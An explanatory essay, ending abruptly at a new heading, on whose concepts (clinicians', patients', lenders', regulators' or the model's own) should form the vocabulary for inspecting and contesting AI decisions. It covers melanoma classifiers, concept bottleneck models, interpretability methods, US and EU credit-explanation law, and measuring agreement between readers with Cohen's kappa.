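# Whose concepts should form the vocabulary for overseeing AI decisions

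## What a concept vocabulary does in the oversight of an AI decision

A concept vocabulary is the list of named concepts that people use to inspect, correct or contest an AI system's decisions. The list might include "short credit history" for a system that assesses loan applications, or "irregular border" for one that classifies photographs of skin. Most image classifiers do not compute with named concepts. They pass pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each diagnosis, and the numbers in between have no labels. Anyone who has to answer for the decision needs words for these intermediate steps, and someone has to choose them. The words can come from a trained profession, ordinary speech or the distinctions that the model has learned to draw, and these sources often conflict.

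### One lesion, three descriptions

A classifier, for example, receives a photograph of a mole and returns a probability of melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths. A dermatologist reads the output, decides whether to remove the mole, and explains the decision to the patient.

Patients have many words of their own for what they see on their skin. Walter, Birt and colleagues (2014) interviewed 63 people in England and Scotland for *‘This isn't what mine looked like’*, all within ten weeks of a melanoma diagnosis. One man described his melanoma as "like a black fly squashed on a mirror", and many people called theirs "just a little spot". Most said that what they saw did not match their mental image of a melanoma. A woman of 39 remembered hers as neat and symmetrical, with sharp edges. She found that it resembled the pictures on the leaflet only when the dermatologist enlarged it on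 a screen.

A dermatologist might describe the same mole differently. The common checklist is ABCDE, which *Patient-identified early clinical warning signs of nodular melanoma* expands as asymmetry, irregular border, varied colour, a diameter above 6 mm and evolution, meaning change over time. The woman did not see the first two. The dermatologist would also use a dermatoscope, an instrument that brings out features invisible to the naked eye, to look for structures such as a pigment network. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) define this in *DEVO*, a formal dictionary of dermoscopic terms, as interconnecting pigmented lines around large paler circles. According to Zhang and colleagues, even the experts have two competing terminologies. One uses metaphors such as "leaf-like areas", while the other builds every description from a few basic shapes such as lines, dots and circles. An international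 consensus conference mapped the two terminologies to each other, but some of the metaphors have no counterpart among the shape-based terms.

The model's description of a photograph is a long list of numbers. Some combination of them may track the pigment network, and another may track something no dermatologist would accept as a reason. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that neural networks tend to use every feature that correlates with the diagnosis, including the rulers and surgical skin marks that appear in clinical photographs. A classifier that relies on rulers could be right about most of the photographs in its test set and still be useless on photographs without them.

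### Building the concepts into the model

One way to get named concepts into the decision is to require the model to compute the decision from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its standard form. A first network g, the concept detector, maps the input x, here the photograph, to a list of concept values, c = g(x). A second function f computes the decision from those values alone, y = f(c). Training the model requires photographs on which people have marked both the diagnosis and every concept.

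*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on such models, splits the concept step into two jobs that earlier work had treated as one. Somebody decides which concepts to use and what they mean, and then the system detects them in the data. Disagreements over vocabulary belong to the first job, though they can easily look like failures of the second.

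Suppose f is linear and uses three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The weights are invented for this example. The classifier reports melanoma when the score is above zero.

| Concept | Weight | Detector's value | Contribution | Value after correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Irregular border | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
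| Atypical pigment network | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Constant | | | −3.00 | | −3.00 |
| Score | | | −0.95 | | 1.05 |

With the detector's own values, the score is −0.95. The logistic formula converts this to a melanoma probability of about 28%, so the classifier reports a benign mole. The dermatologist looks at the image, finds an atypical network that the detector missed, and changes the value for that concept from 0.1 to 0.9. The score rises to 1.05 and the probability to about 74%, and the output changes to melanoma. This kind of edit, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its decision, is called an intervention. It changes only the value inside the model. Koh and colleagues stress that the concept need not cause the disease. For example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve a prediction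 of arthritis.

The woman from the interviews can make an edit too. She would say her mole has sharp edges, so she sets "irregular border" to 0. The score drops by 1.20 to −0.15, and the output goes back to benign. She may have described her skin accurately, but she applied an everyday sense of "border" to a concept whose weight came from dermatologists' labels. If her mole had started to bleed, she could not have entered that, although Walter and colleagues' patients with thick melanomas, which have the worse prognosis, reported bleeding, oozing and itching more often.

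The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depends on the task. Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from about 36,000 knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best bottleneck versions had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misnamed 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. Correcting the concept values reduced errors in both tasks. For the knees, replacing two concept values with the recorded ones reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated from stored labels and not tested in studies with real users.

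In the same experiments, when the researchers trained both stages together and gave the concept labels very little weight, inserting the true concept values made the knee grades slightly worse. The value labelled "bone spur" had drifted away from bone spurs towards whatever helped the final grade. A related fault is leakage, where a concept's value carries information that does not belong to the named concept. In both cases, somebody has to check whether the value matches its label.

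Newer systems need far fewer hand-made labels. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) used a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text, to score each dermoscopic concept by how closely the photograph matches the concept's name. A language model then gives a diagnosis from the list of concepts, which the doctor can correct in plain text. The best combinations beat a standard concept bottleneck model by 1.5% to 8% in balanced accuracy on three collections of skin images. In such a system, a concept's meaning comes from how caption writers used the word. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes dermatology models of this type trained on between 100,000 and a million image–text pairs, and warns that vision-language models can neglect the image and rely on what the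 text makes likely. "Atypical network" might then be listed because the phrase often appears next to "melanoma" in print.

### Looking for concepts in a finished model

Many classifiers have no bottleneck, and their owners may not want to retrain them. Several methods search for concepts inside the network after training.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from that activity whether a knee has bone spurs, the information is present, but the network may not use it for the decision. Koh and colleagues ran probes on their ordinary networks and got worse concept predictions than from the bottleneck. On the birds, the average error per attribute was 9% with probes and 3% with the bottleneck.

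*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses concept activation vectors to test whether a concept influences a network's decisions. The method starts with a set of pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. It runs both sets through the network, records the activity at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets. For an image x with activity a(x) at that layer and class score h, ∇h(a(x)) · v is the rate at which the score rises as the activity moves towards the concept. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images for which this rate is positive. Because random pictures also yield a vector, the method repeats the training, typically 500 times, and discards concepts whose scores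 do not differ consistently from one half. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the method found that one type of aneurysm, a sign of moderate disease, was influencing the grade for mild disease. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but the method provides no way to do that.

Whoever picks the example pictures for a concept also determines what the concept means. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

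A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first one's activity into many features, few of them active at once, without needing a list of concepts in advance. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), a study of microscope slides, describes how one works. An encoder computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the first network's activity, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and h has more entries than x. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of feature directions, with the entries of h as weights. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The study settled on 2,048 features and acknowledges that training does not guarantee that any of them matches a human concept, although many seem to. People name the features afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*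 (2026) reports features that follow anatomy and can be described in words, in image models trained without anatomical labels.

### Four uses of one list

People ask quite different things of a concept vocabulary, and it helps to keep four uses apart.

- Reviewing a case. The dermatologist wants to know whether the features behind this diagnosis are ones she can find on this patient. A heat map over the photograph is a poor substitute for named concepts, because it shows where the network was sensitive and leaves her to guess why. Chanda and colleagues point out that a doctor who finds a real sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will tend to assume that the network used it. Image-based explanations are nevertheless the most common kind: *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found them in 17 of 26 papers on skin cancer, and textual explanations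 in dermatologists' concepts in only eight.
- Correcting a case. This needs concepts that actually feed into the decision, and a person who uses each word in the sense that the training labels gave it.
- Contesting a decision. The patient, or somebody acting for the patient, argues that the decision was wrong. They need words they can apply themselves, and a way to raise facts for which the list has no entry.
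- Auditing the system. A developer or inspector looks for patterns over thousands of decisions. Chanda and colleagues consider concept vectors computed over a whole dataset well suited to this kind of quality check and unsuitable for explaining a single lesion. Audits also need concepts that no diagnostician would put on a list. Kim and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network.

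These uses can need different concepts. For example, "ruler" belongs in any audit of a skin classifier but not in an explanation of why a mole looks dangerous.

### Where human and machine concepts overlap

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes what humans know and what a machine knows as two overlapping sets, H and M, with some concepts belonging to only one of them. For a skin classifier that receives a single photograph, "evolution" lies outside M because one photograph cannot show change over time. A texture that predicts melanoma but has no name would lie outside H.

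Most of the evidence that machines have useful concepts humans lack comes from games. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activity that carried information absent from human games and that helped a second AI agent play. They then turned these directions into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found more of its moves in new positions than they had before. The sample is small, but the result shows that human experts can learn concepts that were foreign to them.

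The overlap is less comfortable than the picture suggests. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts which seem to be shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name invites people to assume that the unit matches their own idea of sentiment in cases nobody has tested. (They would rather give such things a new word, a neologism.)

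Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that mismatched concepts undermine more than explanations. They think people and AI systems must share concepts before the systems can be given human values. A young child who thinks that a taller glass must hold more juice will struggle to agree with an adult on a fair division, even if both care about fairness. An image classifier has a similar problem if it has learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind wolves.

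An earlier paper puts the argument into mathematics. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider a machine that watches a person act and infers what the person wants. Let T be how the world really works and T̃ the person's simplified picture of it. If the machine assumes that the person plans with T, the resulting loss in performance can be as large as

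γ·R / (1 − γ)² × the largest difference between T and T̃,

where R is the greatest possible reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front of R is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900. This is a ceiling, so the paper also gives a case in which the damage occurs. Alice prefers a bakery that she could reach only through an unlocked building. She does not know that the building is open, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. A simulated observer that ignores her ignorance concludes, with confidence, that she prefers fast food. One that infers her beliefs about the buildings along with her preferences gets it right, and the judgements of 100 human participants came much closer to that second observer's.

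The example supports a somewhat weaker claim than the titles of the two papers. The successful observer knows about the open building, works out that Alice does not, and interprets her behaviour accordingly. It needed a good model of her concepts, but it could keep its own. If that carries over to the clinic, a classifier might keep using distinctions that no patient has, provided that something reliably translates between those distinctions and the patients' concepts.

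### "Whose concepts?"

In *From Found to Designed* (July 2026), Shani frames the choice as "Whose concepts?" The paper classifies ways of giving large language models concepts by the source of the concepts and the stage at which they enter. People can impose concepts from outside, for instance from an ontology, or derive them from the model's own representations. The concepts can enter through the training objective, through the architecture, at inference, or through interpretation after training. Under this classification, a bottleneck model with dermatologists' categories imposes outside concepts through the architecture, and a sparse autoencoder derives concepts from the model after training.

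Shani cites better interpretability and closer alignment with people as advantages of imposed concepts. But these concepts restrict what the model can discover, and if people fix them too early, the model may merge categories that experience would have kept separate. Concepts derived from the model can capture regularities that nobody thought to list, but they may diverge from the way humans organise the world. Researchers can also be less sure that the concepts they found are really there, since a retrained autoencoder recovers only some of the same features.

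*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes much the same trade-off in terms of labour. Human labels give people grounds for trust and control over the concepts, but they require an enormous amount of annotation. A model can learn concepts without annotation, but these have no names, so the people affected have to work out what they mean.

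The human side in the skin clinic includes at least two parties, the dermatologist and the patient, though both accounts treat it as one. A vocabulary imposed from a dermatology textbook may be nearly as foreign to the patient as one taken from the network. Shani holds that neither source is always preferable and that the right balance depends on what the model is for. The dermatologist, the patient and the auditor would each describe the model's purpose differently.

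## Establishing who will use the vocabulary and what the law requires of it

Choosing a concept vocabulary starts with listing who will use it and what each of them must do with its terms. Credit is a clearer example of this than skin lesions. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what an explanation of a credit score must contain. The designer of a credit vocabulary therefore starts with some terms the law requires and others it forbids.

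The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is a convenient guide to who will use the vocabulary. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about lending, work, housing, health care and several other fields, and it applies from January 1, 2027. It has separate provisions for the person who reviews a decision, the consumer, the "deployer" (the company that uses the system) and the developer who supplies it.

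### What each user has to do with a term

A loan officer who reviews a refusal has to recognise the concept in the applicant's papers without the model's help. The Colorado law requires a reviewer to have authority to override the decision and to consider the primary evidence, and it forbids simply defaulting to the system's output. The officer can check "limited credit experience" by counting the accounts and years in the credit file, but no document shows "elevated behavioural risk", so she can only accept or reject the model's value. She needs a criterion that she can apply to documents and that matches the training labels, as with "irregular border".

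The applicant has to recognise her own circumstances in the term and know what evidence would count against it. The standard US list of reasons for denying credit includes "temporary or irregular employment". A driver who has worked for the same delivery company for six years, with different hours each week, may well think this is false in her case. She could be wrong about the lender's definition, but she can't tell from the phrase alone.

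Her legal position may also depend on how the system arrived at the value. In Colorado, consumers can have factually incorrect personal data corrected, but this right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. If the lender's records show three job changes and she made only one, she can demand a correction. If a network calculates a value of 0.8 for "irregular employment" from her bank deposits, the lender could call that a prediction and refuse to change it, so terms tied to recorded facts are easier for her to challenge.

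The applicant may not get a human reviewer, in which case she depends entirely on the wording of the notice. The Colorado law requires human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules on when companies may decline a request.

Auditors and regulators need to count refusals by reason. To find out whether refusals for "limited credit experience" fall mostly on recent immigrants, for example, they need the phrase to mean the same thing in January and in June, and preferably at every lender. Colorado deployers must keep records for at least three years, and the law suggests version numbers and changelogs. Storing each concept's definition as well would be sensible, since a count is of little use if the meaning changed partway through. Auditors also need concepts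 that no lender may give as a reason, such as sex or national origin, to check whether a permitted reason is a proxy for one of them.

The developer has to define the term so that a detector can learn it, and precisely enough for two people labelling the same file to agree. "Irregular employment" might become "income below half the monthly average in at least three of the past 24 months". This is easier to test than the original phrase, but the delivery driver would probably not recognise it as a description of her job. Colorado developers must also tell deployers about updates likely to affect a system's outputs in ways that matter for its intended use. Retraining a detector so that it applies "irregular employment" to a different set of people would seem to be such an update, even if the model's overall accuracy has not changed.

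### The American list of reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US creditor that refuses an application must be ready to give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in its Regulation B, which bars a creditor from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of 23 reasons, among them "no credit file", "bankruptcy" and "length of residence", followed by "Other, specify". The checklist is in effect a vocabulary of concepts that creditors commonly consider. Creditors must adapt it when their own factors differ. For example, a creditor that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than the broader "insufficient credit references". Ticking the closest entry does not satisfy the rule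 if the creditor used a different factor.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the regulation, lets creditors describe the refusal itself in any words they like. They also do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, they can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

The CFPB then applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with models so complex that the lender cannot tell why they refused an applicant. It said that lenders may not use such a model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own system is no defence. Many lenders use a second method to explain a model's decisions after the fact. The circular warned that these explanations are approximations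 and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklist. According to the circular, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. (The checklist has no entry for profession, but the CFPB's sample letter for credit-scoring systems lists "type of occupation".) If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

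The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This has less practical effect than it might seem, because the circulars were, by their own description, general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The rule against ticking the closest entry comes from Regulation B's own appendix. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) also points out that regulators and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance, and that state enforcement and private lawsuits continue.

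The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One does affect auditors, because the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-press column by the head of a risk-management company, describes a May 5, 2026 circular that restates the 2022 position. The report is unconfirmed, but lenders would have the same basic duty with or without the circular. The 2025 withdrawal did weaken the CFPB's examples about professions and purchases, which a lender can now more easily dispute as one agency's former reading of the word "specific".

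### A refusal with no matching entry

Suppose a lender scores applications by adding up points for four factors and approves totals of 435 or more. One factor is the share of an applicant's card spending that goes to pawn shops. The numbers below are invented, but the factor has a precedent. The 2023 circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had restricted customers' credit lines partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

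| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to the loan | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| Length of employment | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| Credit experience | 115 | 120 | −5 |
| Share of card spending at pawn shops | 20 | 85 | −65 |
| Total | 375 | 450 | −75 |

The applicant is 60 points short. Average points for the pawn-shop factor would have raised her score to 440 and got her the loan, while average points for income would have raised it only to 385. The pawn-shop factor is clearly the principal reason, but the checklist has no entry for it. The lender could fill in the form in at least three ways.

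- "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." This is a ready-made entry and contains some truth, since she did lose a few points on income. If she believes it, she may wait for a pay rise, apply again and get the same answer. The lender has ticked the closest entry, which Regulation B does not allow.
- "Other: purchasing history." This is true, but she cannot tell which purchases the lender means.
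- "Other: 30% of your card spending in the past year was at pawn shops." This names the factor that the lender scored, at a level of detail she can check against her own statements.

With the third wording, she might discover that most of the money went to a shop where she buys second-hand tools. The lender's system classes a business as a pawn shop if the card network does, whereas she thinks of a pawn shop as a place where people in trouble borrow against their belongings, which she has never done. The lender may reply that the statistical pattern holds for everyone who shops there, whatever they buy, but they would at least be arguing about the factor that decided the case. The 2023 circular also noted that naming a factor accurately does not make it lawful to use, but neither she nor a regulator can challenge a factor that the notice conceals.

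If the lender used a concept bottleneck model, the third wording would require "pawn-shop spending" to be one of the bottleneck's concepts. A model with only the 23 standard concepts might still pick up the pattern through leakage, for instance by raising the value of "excessive obligations in relation to income" for people who use pawn shops. The notice would then mislead the applicant even though it matched the model's explanation.

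### The European duties

The EU has no official checklist. Its AI Act, the general law on AI systems, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Two of the Act's articles are relevant to the vocabulary.

Article 14 serves the reviewer by requiring developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of the human tendency to trust automated results too much. The article does not prescribe named concepts, but a loan officer who sees only a score of 375 would struggle to interpret it correctly or know when to override it.

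Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly harms ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, and applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. A skin classifier would normally be high-risk as a medical device rather than as an Annex III use, so Article 86 would not entitle the melanoma patient to an explanation.

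The Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 8, 2026, postponed this. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the original text. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses and medical devices among the regulated products. Article 14 therefore applies to a credit model from December 2027 and to a skin classifier from August 2028. It is less certain that Article 86 was postponed too, because it is in a separate chapter from the duties on high-risk systems.

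European applicants do not have to wait for either date, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

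An expert appointed by a Viennese court listed what the agency should disclose, including the data on CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, so that she can express her view and contest the decision. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version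 uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant", and the Court decided that these senses complement one another.

The Court also suggested that it may be sufficient to explain a credit profile by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The pawn-shop applicant could learn that she would have got the loan if less than 3% of her card spending had gone to such shops. With a concept bottleneck model, the lender can intervene to calculate how changing concept values would have changed the result, but the Court was referring to changes in personal data. If the lender tells the applicant that "financial stability" would have had to be 0.7 instead of 0.4, she still doesn't know which facts about her produced the 0.4. Any of several changes, including a much higher income, could also have reversed the decision,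 and the lender chooses which of them to mention.

This GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but it can sometimes apply even when a bank employee signs the refusal. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract.

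### Where the demands conflict

The wording "30% of your card spending in the past year was at pawn shops" is best for the applicant but awkward for a regulator. Ticks against 23 standard entries are easy to count across lenders. Someone has to sort free-text reasons first and decide whether one lender's "pawn shops" and another's "short-term cash businesses" are the same concept.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority could receive the exact definition of "irregular employment" while the applicant gets only the phrase. Colorado's law also lets companies withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the consumer they have done so. These rules determine who must disclose what, but not who has the moral standing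 to define the term.

The hardest conflict is between accuracy and intelligibility. US law accepts reasons that puzzle the applicant. The official comments give the example of "age of automobile", which a creditor must disclose if its scoring system used it. Everybody knows what the term means, but the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Under the Court of Justice's standard, the creditor would probably have to add some explanation.

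A concept that the model has learned for itself may have no description that is both accurate and easy to understand. Suppose the lender replaces its four factors with a network that reads the whole transaction record, and a sparse autoencoder finds that one feature drives most refusals. The feature is active when small purchases cluster just before payday, but only in accounts with few standing orders, and more strongly in winter. Few applicants could use that exact description to contest a refusal. "Irregular spending" is easier to understand, but it also describes thousands of people whom the model approves, so in the United States the lender would again have to choose the closest phrase. Under the CFPB's 2022 reading of the law, a lender that could not state the reason specifically and accurately was not allowed to use the model.

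## Measuring how far people and models disagree about concepts

A designer can measure how far the candidate vocabularies differ before choosing one. The basic method is to collect cases, ask the people who will use the vocabulary to judge independently whether each term applies to each case, and run the concept detector on the same cases. Measuring is more reliable than guessing, because people overestimate how many others share their concepts.

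### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two dermatologists look at photographs of 100 lesions and mark each one for "irregular border". The numbers are invented.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First reader: no | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 70 lesions, which sounds respectable, but two people who answered at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

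κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share to expect if both readers kept their own rate of yes answers but handed them out at random. Each reader said yes to 45% of the lesions, so p_e = 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.505, and κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair", although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

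Kappa matters most for rare concepts. Suppose two readers check 100 lesions for a rare sign. Both say yes to 2 lesions, both say no to 90, and each reader alone says yes to 4 of the other 8. They agree on 92% of the lesions, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who each say yes to 6 lesions in 100 would agree on about 89% of them by chance. The 92% agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the readers share the concept.

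Kappa can also hide the kind of disagreement. Suppose the first reader had called all 30 disputed lesions in the first example irregular and the second had called none of them irregular. Kappa would rise to 0.44, although the first reader would now be saying yes twice as often as the second. The readers might be judging the same feature by different thresholds, which a written threshold could fix. An even split of 15 and 15 suggests that they are attending to different features, or that one of them is careless. The whole table is worth keeping because it shows how the disagreements split.

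To rule out carelessness, the designer can show the readers the same photographs again a few weeks later. If the first reader contradicts herself on 30 lesions, her disagreement with a colleague is weak evidence that their concepts differ. But if she repeats nearly all her answers, the difference between them is probably stable.

The concept detector can replace either reader in the table once someone picks a cut-off above which its value counts as a yes. Suppose its kappa is 0.60 with the first dermatologist and 0.35 with the second. Anyone who then calls the detector wrong about borders because the second dermatologist disagrees with it is siding with that dermatologist against the first.

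### Experts who disagree with each other

Dermatologists disagree with each other about their own criteria. In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003), Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues had 40 experienced dermatoscope users assess 108 lesions over the internet. Their agreement with each other was fair to good on the diagnosis, but poor to fair on most of the individual criteria. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was good to excellent, so each reader applied the criteria fairly consistently, but differently from colleagues.

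The dermatologists agree more on the decision than on the features that are supposed to explain it. This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, which need labels for those features. A developer can average several readers' labels to make them more stable, but the average may not match how any one dermatologist uses the term, including the one who will later correct the model.

Some disagreements between experts come from their jobs. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning Among Tree Experts*, asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort trees into groups. The taxonomists and the maintenance workers gave different weights to the trees' physical features. The landscapers sorted largely by how trees are used in a landscape. But they did not rely on those groups when they reasoned about which trees share properties. They evidently had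 more than one way of organising trees and used the one that suited the task.

That last result matters for how designers study people's concepts. A designer who wants to know how loan officers would apply "irregular employment" when reviewing a refusal should give them refusals to review. Asking them to sort applicants' employment histories into piles may instead show how they organise their files.

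Expertise does not reliably bring people closer to the official scheme either. Boster and Johnson, in *Form or Function* (1989), found that commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish agreed less with scientific taxonomy than novices' groupings did. This may be because the fishermen used knowledge from their work, such as how to catch a fish or what it sells for, while the novices had only appearance to go on.

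Experts and novices can also agree on which things belong to a category but differ on what makes a good example of it. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. The novices favoured familiar trees, while the experts favoured trees close to an ideal, which meant tall ones. A common theory, that the best examples are those most similar to the category's other members, did not explain either group's ratings. If a developer building a concept detector asks dermatologists for 30 good pictures of an irregular border and they supply ideal specimens, the detector may learn little about the borderline cases that are common in a clinic.

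The right level of detail also differs between experts and lay users. Most people find one level of a hierarchy the most natural for naming things and telling them apart, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "sparrow". In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested experts in their own field and in one they knew less well. In their own field, the experts distinguished finer categories as sharply as those at the usual level. Lay users given a vocabulary at the experts' level therefore have to make distinctions that come less easily to them, even when they know the words.

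### What lay people take the words to mean

Kappa measures agreement between two readers without assuming that either is correct. Surveys of patients' understanding usually take the clinician's meaning as correct and count how many people understand it, which is reasonable when a doctor is trying to tell a patient something.

For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. Participants answered some questions by marking a phrase as good news, bad news or "unsure", and others by explaining a phrase in their own words.

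| Phrase | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | 96% |
| Chest X-ray was "unremarkable" | 80% |
| Tumor is "progressing" | 79% |
| Lymph nodes are "positive" | 67% |
| Neurological exam is "grossly intact" | 41% |
| "Bugs in your urine" | 29% |
| X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | 21% |
| "Occult infection" | 2% |

The worst results came mainly from ordinary words with a special medical sense. More people thought that an occult infection had something to do with a curse than knew that it meant a hidden infection. On the "impressive" X-ray, someone choosing at random among the three options would have been right a third of the time, so the 21% suggests that many people confidently applied the everyday meaning. A patient who meets an unknown word can ask about it, but one who thinks she already understands the word has no reason to. (On the whole,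 though, people who were more confident in an answer were more likely to be right.)

Rewording removed some of the misunderstanding. Only 11% knew what "NPO" meant, but 75% understood "nothing by mouth". Similarly, 87% understood a statement that a blood culture was negative, and 97% understood one that tests showed no infection in the blood. In these pairs, the doctors and the public shared the concept and differed only over its label. Designers should try a plainer label before concluding that patients lack the concept.

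The respondents were volunteers at a fair rather than worried patients, and 65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US population, but education made a significant difference for only two of the phrases. Understanding may also change with events. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that Covid testing taught the public what a negative result is. Harp, in the medical news service JournalFeed, describes a later survey of 71 teenagers at the same fair, 97% of whom understood what a negative cancer screening meant.

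### Hidden variety in common words

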